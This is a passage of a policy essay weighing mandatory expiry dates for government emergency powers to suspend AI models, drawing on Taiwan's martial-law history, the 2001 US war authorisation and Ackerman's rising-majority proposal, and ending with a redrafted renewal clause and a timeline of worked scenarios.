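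But the events of 2026 don't suggest that the American government is generally timid. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and restricted the company's models in June. The Brennan Center noted that the June action raised questions about whether the dispute behind the March designation had played a part. Officials may hesitate to act against most developers but not against one they already dislike, though two actions against a single company are too few to tell.

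### Six premises

The argument for a mandatory expiry date on emergency powers over AI depends on six premises:

1. Officials sometimes keep an emergency power after the reason for it has weakened or disappeared.
2. A power that continues by default can survive even when its supporters could not have gathered the votes to renew it.
3. An expiry date forces the government to ask for the power again, which gives someone else a chance to refuse it or narrow it.
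4. The people who vote on renewal are independent enough, and know enough, to refuse.
5. Losing a power that is still needed usually does less harm than keeping one that is not.
6. Emergency powers over AI resemble earlier emergency powers in these respects.

Taiwan's history strongly supports the first two. The KMT kept its wartime powers after it had practically given up on recovering the mainland. In 1954, too few National Assembly delegates were present to amend the constitution, and the Provisions stayed in force anyway.

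The evidence from Taiwan on the third premise is mixed. The legislators' terms were due to end in 1951, 1952 and 1953, and each time the legislators agreed to extend them. The earthquake decree of 1999 did end on time, but by then Taiwan was a democracy.

The fourth premise was false in Taiwan until the 1990s. Delegates had a personal interest in renewal and depended on the security agencies for information about the threat.

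On the fifth, Taiwan offers one piece of evidence. In 1987 the government lifted martial law while insisting that the Communist threat had not diminished, and no invasion or uprising followed. The government still had the Temporary Provisions and a new national security law, so this doesn't prove that Taiwan could have managed without any special powers. But it evidently needed military trials of civilians less than it had claimed.

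The sixth premise is true of who judges the danger and of the secrecy around it, but not of the institutions that would decide on renewal. Elections and courts make an AI emergency less likely to last for decades. They also make an expiry date more likely to work, because legislators who face voters can refuse a renewal.

### Would a date have changed anything in Taiwan?

A critic could object that a one-party state would have renewed its powers anyway, and from 1960 it probably would have. Even if the Provisions had lapsed in the 1950s for lack of a quorum, Chiang's government would have had strong reason to get around the rule.

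The objection limits what Taiwan's history can show, but it applies less to an American or British AI law, because elected legislators there can refuse a renewal, as Congress did with section 702 in 2026.

One case proves little, especially one that stands out because it lasted 43 years. Taiwan's history cannot show how often emergency powers persist, but it shows how they can persist and that setting a review date is not enough to prevent it. The same pattern has appeared in a democracy. Lauenroth describes the US law of September 2001 that authorised the president to use military force against those responsible for that month's attacks. It had no expiry date, and members of Congress reassured one another that they could change it later. Presidents have since invoked it nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen. Congress repeatedly failed to revise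 it, even when most members supported the fighting.

That experience is a problem for King's view that Congress can simply amend the FRONTIER Act when AI changes. Congress could also have amended the 2001 law, but Rozenshtein noted in late 2025 that it was still in effect.

### A lapse at the worst moment

Unlike a war, which eventually ends, the danger from AI may grow. A power that Congress created in 2027 with a five-year limit might expire in 2032, just as models became far more dangerous. Legislators who saw the danger could vote to renew it, but they might be deadlocked over something else, as in late 2025, when the Defense Production Act lapsed during a government shutdown.

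Lauenroth concedes that a lapse in a critical security power could be far more serious than an ordinary shutdown, but answers that a policy ought to have majority support. An expiry date prevents a president and a minority in Congress from keeping a power that most members want to end, but it does not guarantee majority rule. As Lauenroth also notes, Senate rules would let about 40 of the 100 senators block a renewal, so a minority could end a power that most members want to keep.

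A lapse could also do damage that takes years to repair. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate advanced AI before they know whether they will need to. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Experts might be reluctant to join an office that could soon close.

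The Cyber Safety Review Board shows how easily such an office can be abolished. The Canary Institute recounts that the board, which investigated major cyberattacks, was set up in 2022 under an executive order, not a statute. In January 2025 the government dissolved it with a memo while it was investigating the hacking of American telecommunications companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has lasted about sixty years because Congress wrote its duties and funding into law.

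This is a good argument for making the office, its testing and its incident reports permanent, but a weaker one for the power to suspend a model. Congress could let that power expire and keep the experts who would advise on renewing it.

If the danger grows, the original law is also more likely to be out of date. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one, whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. King sees a similar flaw in the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, which officials could not lower. A renewal would give Congress a chance to extend the power to models that the original law had missed.

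The risk of a lapse is more serious for AI laws than it was for Taiwan's emergency powers, but it comes mostly from legislative deadlock and can be reduced. The Niskanen Center's *There’s Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* supports pairing automatic expiry with expedited procedures, so that Congress can vote on an extension in time.

### Routine renewals and industry pressure

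Renewal can become a formality, as it has for most American national emergencies. But even a renewal that nobody seriously opposes may lead the government to publish information. Before Congress renewed section 702 in April 2024, the government declassified what Lauenroth calls an unprecedented number of documents, including court opinions and internal policies, to show that the power was worth keeping. A president who renews an emergency alone doesn't have to persuade anyone, so has little reason to publish anything.

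A more serious objection is that expiry dates make it easier for companies to weaken the law. Companies need a majority to change a permanent law, but if the law is about to expire, they only have to delay the renewal vote, and they can demand concessions for letting it go ahead. Khan (2026) makes the related point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that an agency that keeps revising its own standards gives the companies with the most technical expertise a constant opportunity to influence it.

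Dickinson and Frazier, by contrast, describe sunset clauses as a protection against capture, in which a law comes to serve the industry it was supposed to regulate. Both views can be right, because they fit different laws. An expiry date threatens rules that large companies like, such as one that keeps out smaller competitors, as well as rules they dislike, which probably include a power to shut down their products.

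AI companies have already had provisions of this kind removed from bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. This was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. New York's legislature also dropped mandatory outside audits from its main AI safety bill after fierce opposition.

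These examples show that companies can weaken a law before it passes. An expiry date would give them another chance at each renewal. This matters more for AI than for surveillance or martial law, because the foreigners whose messages American agencies collect under section 702 have little influence over lawmakers, and Taiwan's dissidents had none. Longer intervals between renewals would give companies fewer chances, but would also mean less frequent scrutiny.

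### Does a date make a bad power easier to pass?

Legislators may accept a harsher measure if they believe it is temporary. Frazier counts this as an advantage because it can win support for bold action in a crisis. Lauenroth discusses the legal scholar Emily Berman's opposing argument that a sunset clause leads legislators to look for a short-term fix instead of the best long-term balance between security and liberty.

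Lauenroth replies that Congress overreacts to disasters whether or not a law is temporary, and gives the 2001 law on military force as an example. The example shows that legislators can overreact without a sunset clause, but not that a sunset clause never makes overreaction worse. Calling a measure temporary doesn't always help it pass. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. As LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* recounts, they renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and shortened it to five years, but the Senate still removed it by 99 votes to 1.

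The objection has little force for the current American bills. Both already contain a permanent power, and their supporters haven't asked for an expiry date. Adding one would limit the power without having been a concession made to get it. The objection would matter much more after a major AI disaster, when a government might offer an expiry date to get powers that legislators would otherwise refuse.

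### What else could limit the powers

A narrow trigger is the most obvious alternative to an expiry date. If officials can act only against a precisely defined danger, they have less room to abuse their powers. Congress tried this in 2001, when it rejected President Bush's request for authority against terrorism in general and authorised force only against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and those who had harboured them. Presidents later stretched the law to cover "associated forces", including the Islamic State, although most legal scholars thought it did not apply to that group. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, has attracted similar complaints. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent* accused President Biden of abusing it to regulate AI.

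Lauenroth concludes that a time limit is far more effective than a limit on a power's purpose. The 2001 law cannot prove this, because it had no time limit to compare, but it does show that a narrow purpose may widen over time. For AI, the purpose is unclear from the start. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, one of the dangers the bills are meant to address. A narrow trigger is still worth having, because it limits the first use of a power, which an expiry date does not.

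Prompt court review would help a company most in the first days of an unlawful order. Judges have been willing to question the government's national security claims. According to Diamond, five courts blocked the Trump administration from halting construction of offshore wind farms on security grounds. When officials appear to act in bad faith, Diamond wants courts to go further, for example by holding hearings on the evidence and giving challengers better access to government documents.

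But a court mainly decides whether officials have broken the law. Nearly 100 American emergency provisions have no meaningful condition except that the president has declared an emergency, so a judge may have no standard to apply. A court also cannot normally abolish a lawful power just because it is no longer needed. And someone has to bring a case. A developer, especially one that wants government contracts, might prefer to settle with the government and leave its users without a ruling.

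Compulsory reporting would give legislators and courts better evidence, and Winter and Bullock also expect a better-informed government to react less drastically in an emergency. But a reporting duty works only if companies know what to report. OpenAI did not file a report under the EU's rules about a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for distributing software. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that unclear wording may have been partly responsible.

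A law could also require officials to review it at regular intervals. Lawfare praised SB 53, a California AI safety law, for requiring regular reassessment of its definitions. Such reviews have had mixed results. Frazier reports that nine American agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of 22 agencies found that 90 percent of reviews led to a change in the text. Neither a report nor a review ends a power unless someone acts on it.

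The last alternative is to let a simple majority of the legislature end the power at any time. The power could not lapse by accident, because it would continue until a majority voted to end it. The British Parliament can already repeal a law by simple majority, though the government largely controls what it votes on. In the United States, the president can veto a repeal, and under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress cannot avoid the veto by writing a law that lets it end the power without the president's signature.

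The main remaining way around it is an expiry date. An expiry date lets a majority in Congress narrow a power as well as end it. Suppose most members wanted to keep the power to suspend AI models but stop officials from using it against models under internal testing. If the power was permanent, the president could veto the change and keep the whole power. If it was about to expire, the president would have to accept the change or lose the power. This seems the strongest reason to prefer an expiry date to the alternatives in the United States, and it doesn't depend on Taiwan's history.

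Congress has come close to adopting this approach for national emergencies. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended each declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, the bill passed committees in both houses in December 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody reintroduced it in the next Congress.

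### Orders, declarations and the power itself

The case for an expiry date is strongest for individual orders. If an order lapses by mistake, the official who issued it can usually replace it the same day, so the risk of a dangerous gap is small. Industry gains little leverage, because no law is up for renewal. Taiwan's history adds only modest support, since presidents issued just 11 emergency decrees under the Provisions. The best Taiwanese evidence is the earthquake decree of 1999, whose end date gave officials a reason to prepare an ordinary law months in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no limit on how long an order lasts, and it should set one. India's internet shutdowns show that a limit on each order achieves little if the same officials can keep issuing new ones.

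The case for expiry dates is also strong for declared emergencies, where Taiwan's history matters most. Taiwan's period of mobilization lasted from 1947 to 1991 because, for most of that time, only the president could end it. American presidents have kept the national emergency over Iran in force even longer, since 1979, by renewing it on their own. An emergency should therefore end unless the legislature votes to continue it. The two AI bills do not provide for a separate declaration of emergency, so this rule would affect them only if Congress added one. It would affect the existing emergencies on foreign technology and on investment in Chinese AI, which the president renews every year.

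The arguments for and against an expiry date are most evenly balanced for the statutory power itself. If legislators deadlocked over renewal, the power could lapse when it was needed, and AI companies could demand concessions at each renewal. Legislators might also conclude that the power is unnecessary because nobody has used it, when officials may have been lucky or too cautious. But a law written in 2026 will probably describe the wrong models within a few years, and a president could veto any attempt to narrow it. Taiwan's history also supports an expiry date for the statute, because limits on individual decrees would not have affected the clauses that did the most lasting damage.

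On balance, an expiry date on the power seems justified in the United States, provided the expert office and its reporting rules are permanent. It is less clearly justified in Britain, where a new majority can repeal a law without a veto. If Congress would accept only one further limit on the FRONTIER Act, it would probably do better to require someone outside the Commerce Department to approve long suspensions. That would protect a company within months, while an expiry date on the power might not help it for years.

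## What must an expiry clause contain to bind?

An expiry clause binds if the power ends unless it is renewed, and if the people who can renew it are not the people using it. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order expires unless renewed, but the people using the power can renew the order themselves, and the power itself has no end date. Most other design choices either stop officials from getting around these two conditions or stop the conditions from ending a power that is still necessary.

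### An end by default

Taiwan's government missed the 1950 review date and kept its powers. A clause therefore has to end the powers on a set date rather than only require a review.

The president's veto makes this more important in the United States. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that Justice Gorsuch described a "one-way ratchet" that moves power to the executive branch when the Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2025 about President Trump's emergency tariffs. According to *The Youngstown Canon* (2021), Trump had already vetoed resolutions to end American involvement in hostilities in Yemen and with Iran.

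Weitzman (2021) argued that the Supreme Court could have upheld Congress's original power to end an emergency without the president's signature. An expiry date has much the same effect as that power, and it doesn't depend on the Court changing its mind.

### Renewal by someone else

The Roman Republic had a strict version of this rule, as Ackerman recounts in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). In a crisis, one of the two consuls appointed a dictator but could not choose himself, and the dictator had to leave office after six months. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and none stayed past the limit.

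American presidents, by contrast, declare and renew emergencies on their own. *Partisan Emergencies* (Glass, 2025) uses its title term for emergencies that a president declares despite serious disagreement about whether the facts amount to one. According to the Cato Institute, Trump said of his 2019 emergency at the Mexican border, "I didn't need to do this." Requiring a written reason would not have helped much there, because nobody else had to accept it.

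For AI, a court seems better suited to renewing a single order, because whether one model is still dangerous is a question of evidence about one company. Whether officials should have the power at all is a political question, so Congress seems the better body to renew it. Both routes slow the government down, but Deeks and Eichensehr argue in *The Evolution and Limits of Friction in Presidentially Declared Emergencies* that such friction can improve policy and protect individual rights.

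The body that votes on renewal also needs a current mandate. Taiwan's National Assembly delegates kept their seats because of the emergency they were supposed to review. Members of Congress face elections, but those defeated in November can still vote until the new Congress meets in January. The Defense Production Act's expiry date of 11 December 2026 falls in that period. A date in spring or early summer would avoid the problem.

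### Fresh evidence and separate votes

The FRONTIER Act rightly requires the Commerce Secretary to make a new written finding for each renewal, but the U.S. House text requires a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the finding. A Secretary who never published methods would never have to test the model again. A better clause would require new tests for each renewal.

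Legislators also need to see the evidence. Congress kept renewing section 215 while its main use was secret. Ackerman would give opposition parties (in the United States, the party that does not hold the presidency) a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would decide what to publish and would report to other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. This would suit AI well, because the opposition would have a reason to look for mistakes but also a reason not to publish instructions for a weapon.

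Each power should also have its own vote. Otherwise, legislators may have to renew a broad emergency power to keep something else, as Taiwan's legislators did with the COVID-19 act.

### Courts during the order, and records after it

The FRONTIER Act bars most court challenges to the first, provisional order. Congress could instead let a court examine the evidence from the first day, while keeping the order in force until the judge has done so. The court should also be able to rule on a company's pending challenge after the order ends.

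Some effects of an order can continue after it ends. The U.S. House version of the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve its model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system runs, which might include users' conversations). The bill sets no date for deleting either. It also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws, with no end date.

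Some records should be kept, though. Taiwan's Grand Justices upheld the bar on appeals from military courts partly because evidence had become hard to collect. A clause should require officials and companies to delete users' data a few months after an order ends, unless it is needed for a court case, but require the government to keep its own file on the decision. Any duty of secrecy should end on a fixed date unless a court extends it.

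### Ackerman's rising majorities

Renewals can become routine even when another body votes on them. Bruce Ackerman, an American law professor, proposed to prevent this by making each renewal harder to win than the last. His proposal was meant for emergencies after a terrorist attack, when the government might detain large numbers of people without the usual evidence.

| Stage | Who must agree | How long it lasts |
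|---|---|---|
| First response | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is in session, otherwise two at most |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months |
| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80 percent | Two months |

After six or seven months, 21 of the 100 US senators could therefore end an emergency. Ackerman expected a president to use the powers more carefully from the start, knowing that the opposition's votes would soon be needed. The rule would also help legislators who were afraid of looking weak, because they could vote for the emergency once or twice before voting against it.

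A government might let the emergency lapse and declare a new one to return to needing only a simple majority. Under Ackerman's plan the threshold would fall as slowly as it had risen. If the government had reached the 80 percent stage, a new emergency would need 70 percent after two months, 60 percent after four and a simple majority only after six.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. The first 21 days and an extension of up to three months need a simple majority, and every later extension needs 60 percent of the National Assembly's members. At the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5 percent, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes. Poland limits an emergency to 90 days plus one extension of 60. Ackerman thought this too rigid, because the emergency ends even if the danger hasn't, which tempts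 officials to break the law.

Any rule that sets a percentage threshold must define what the percentage is measured against, as Taiwan's long dispute over its quorum showed. In April 2026 the House extended section 702 by 261 votes to 111, which was 70 percent of the votes cast but only 60 percent of all seats.

Tribe and Gudridge made the most detailed criticism of Ackerman's plan in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). They argued that much effective work against terrorism, such as translating and sharing information, is unglamorous and continuous, so the government may need narrow powers all the time more than sweeping powers for a few months. They called the plan "short when it needs to be long". They also doubted that it would keep emergency rule short, because if attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would be under emergency rule a tenth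 of the time. They added that once the label "emergency" existed, politicians would find it hard to tell victims' families that an attack which killed a dozen people did not qualify.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's own account of how politicians behave rules out his solution. If politicians exploit panic to gain power, it is hard to see why they would adopt a plan that takes power away from them. This objection seems right about the weeks after an attack but less convincing about calmer times, when legislators don't know which party will hold the presidency in the next crisis. But a frightened majority could repeal the rule if it were in an ordinary statute. Tribe and Gudridge also doubted that the Constitution allows a statute to fix supermajority voting rules for Congress.

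The New York Review of Books criticised Ackerman's plan for replacing prompt court review of detentions with legislative votes. It added that the plan would not stop officials from using other laws to do the same things. The first criticism is strong wherever an order affects particular people or companies, because a legislature is badly placed to judge individual cases.

For AI, the main problem is that the danger may not fade. After seven months, when renewing a suspension would take 80 percent of the vote, 21 senators could put a dangerous model back into use. The first increase, to 60 percent, would change little in the Senate, where most bills already need 60 votes to reach a final vote. Ackerman's short periods, rules on evidence and slowly falling threshold would all be useful in an AI law, but the 80 percent requirement seems too risky for a power that suspends a product rather than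 imprisoning anyone.

### Avoiding a dangerous gap

Four devices can reduce the risk that a power lapses by accident.

- **Staggered dates.** If the power to suspend models, the expert office and the reporting rules do not all expire together, one failed vote cannot end all of them. The dates should also stay away from deadlines for funding the government, because the Defense Production Act lapsed during a shutdown in 2025.
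- **An early vote.** A renewal vote three months before the date leaves time to fix a bill that fails. The law should guarantee the vote, since informal shortcuts are easy to block. In September 2026 Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **A short wind-down.** Existing orders could continue for about 60 days after the power ends. Section 702's transition clause is much more generous, and allows nine months of collection after the lapse.
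- **Continued force during court review.** If the government asks a court for an extension in time, the order should not end just because the judge is slow. This also needs a limit, or a delay in court would become an extension that nobody granted.

### A redrafted renewal rule

The following version of the FRONTIER Act's renewal rule would replace the Secretary's unlimited renewals with an end date for both the order and the power. It assumes that Congress passes the law in 2027.

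1. A final order ends after 90 days unless the federal district court in Washington extends it.
2. The court may extend an order three times, by up to 90 days each time, if the Secretary proves with new tests that the model still presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. The Secretary must apply at least 30 days before the order ends. If the court has not ruled by the end date, the order continues until it does, for 30 days at most.
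4. After the third extension, only an act of Congress can continue the order, for up to a year at a time.
5. Once an order has ended, no federal official may impose substantially the same restriction on the same model under any law, unless the facts are materially different. This rule does not expire.
6. The power to issue and extend orders ends on 30 June 2032 unless Congress renews it. Both houses must vote on renewal by 31 March 2032, in a bill about nothing else. Any order that Congress has not itself continued ends within 60 days of the power.

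Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March 2030 and uses the longest period available at each step. In the first scenario, the company fixes the fault after two months. In the second, the danger lasts three years, until 1 March 2033.

| Date | Danger passes in two months | Danger lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | Provisional order begins | Provisional order begins |
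| 15 April 2030 | Final order replaces it | Final order replaces it |
| 30 April 2030 | Company fixes the fault and asks the Secretary to lift the order | Danger continues |
| 14 May 2030 | Last day for the Secretary to answer | No change |
| 14 June 2030 | Last day to ask the court for an extension; new tests would show no danger | Secretary applies with new test results |
| 14 July 2030 | Order ends, if the Secretary has not already lifted it | Court grants the first of three extensions |
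| 10 April 2031 | | Third extension ends; Congress must have continued the order |
| 31 March 2032 | | Deadline for both houses to vote on renewing the power |
| 10 April 2032 | | Congress must have continued the order for another year |
| 30 June 2032 | | Power ends unless Congress has renewed it |
| 1 March 2033 | | Danger passes |

In the first scenario, an honest Secretary would lift the order by mid-May under either version, because the bill already requires this when the risk is gone. If the Secretary were stubborn or mistaken, the original bill would let them sign a renewal in July, and the company would have to sue under a standard that favours the government. Under the redraft, the Secretary would have to convince a judge before renewing the order. The company could still lose 75 days of business after fixing the fault. Final orders of 30 days would cut this to 15, but the Secretary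 would have to apply to the court on the day the order was issued, before anyone could run new tests.

The redraft does worst in the second scenario. The original bill would let the Secretary keep the model suspended for three years by signing 11 renewals, while the redraft would require three court extensions and two acts of Congress. If Congress were deadlocked in April 2031, a dangerous model could return to use almost two years too early.

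Congress could avoid that by removing the limit of three extensions and letting the court continue the order for as long as the evidence supported it. But judges might come to approve extensions routinely, especially if only the government could test the model. The limit also gives Congress 13 months to write an ordinary law for models of this kind, much as Taiwan's officials did before the earthquake decree expired. The limit seems worth keeping, but only with a guaranteed vote well before the last extension ends.

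If the power itself expired in June 2032, this model would stay suspended, because Congress would have continued that order separately. But the Secretary could not suspend any other model. A president could also cause the lapse by vetoing the renewal. This is a real possibility, since Lau and colleagues recount that Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September 2026, weeks before signing a safety accord with AI executives. A president who held that view would probably not use the power anyway, but the next president would not have it.

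### The exclusivity clause

The clause that bars other legal routes may be the most valuable part of the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, because officials who lose one power often find another, as officials in Taiwan did after martial law ended.

The clause makes other federal restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable. It also bars courts from reading any other law as permitting such restrictions unless that law expressly refers to the emergency section. A later Congress could still pass a replacement law, but it would have to do so openly, and officials could not claim the power from a vague phrase about national security.

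Whether the clause applies depends heavily on the reason an official gives. If the government had cited an imminent catastrophic risk to justify its June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic's models, the clause would have blocked the directive. If it had cited foreign policy, Anthropic would have had to prove that this was not the real reason. Congress could make evasion harder by reversing the burden of proof. For a year after an order ended, an official who restricted the same model under another law would have to show a court that the reason was different from the reason for the order.

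Judges could also help by adopting "authority-matching", a proposed rule of interpretation described on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Courts would presume that a broad emergency law does not grant a new power where a specific law would ordinarily apply to the same action. The FRONTIER Act would be such a specific law, so a president could not easily use the general law on economic emergencies to suspend a model. The rule depends more on what the government did than on its stated reasons, so it would cover some cases that the exclusivity clause misses.

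An expiry date creates a further problem because the exclusivity clause is in the same section as the power. If Congress wrote that the section ends in 2032, both would end, and officials could go back to export and procurement powers that have no time limits. If only the clause survived, no federal official could restrict any model because of an imminent catastrophe, which would be worse. Under the redraft, the ban on repeating an old restriction survives, but officials could use other laws against a new danger.

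### What no drafting can prevent

Legislators may renew a power out of fear. A second article in Notice & Comment argues that security crises produce a "mirage of consensus" in which citizens accept measures they would normally distrust, opponents keep quiet to avoid looking disloyal, and judges and legislative leaders defer to the executive. An expiry clause can require another vote after the fear has passed, but legislators can still vote to renew the power.

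A legislature can also change an expiry clause. Congress could postpone the expiry date in one line of a funding bill, even if the original law required a separate vote, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A constitutional rule would be harder to remove, but Taiwan's Temporary Provisions show that a constitution can also protect emergency powers.

An expiry clause also cannot cover pressure that never becomes an order. A company that wants government contracts might withdraw a model after a phone call from an official. The restriction would have no end date, there would be no finding to publish, and probably nobody would be willing to sue.
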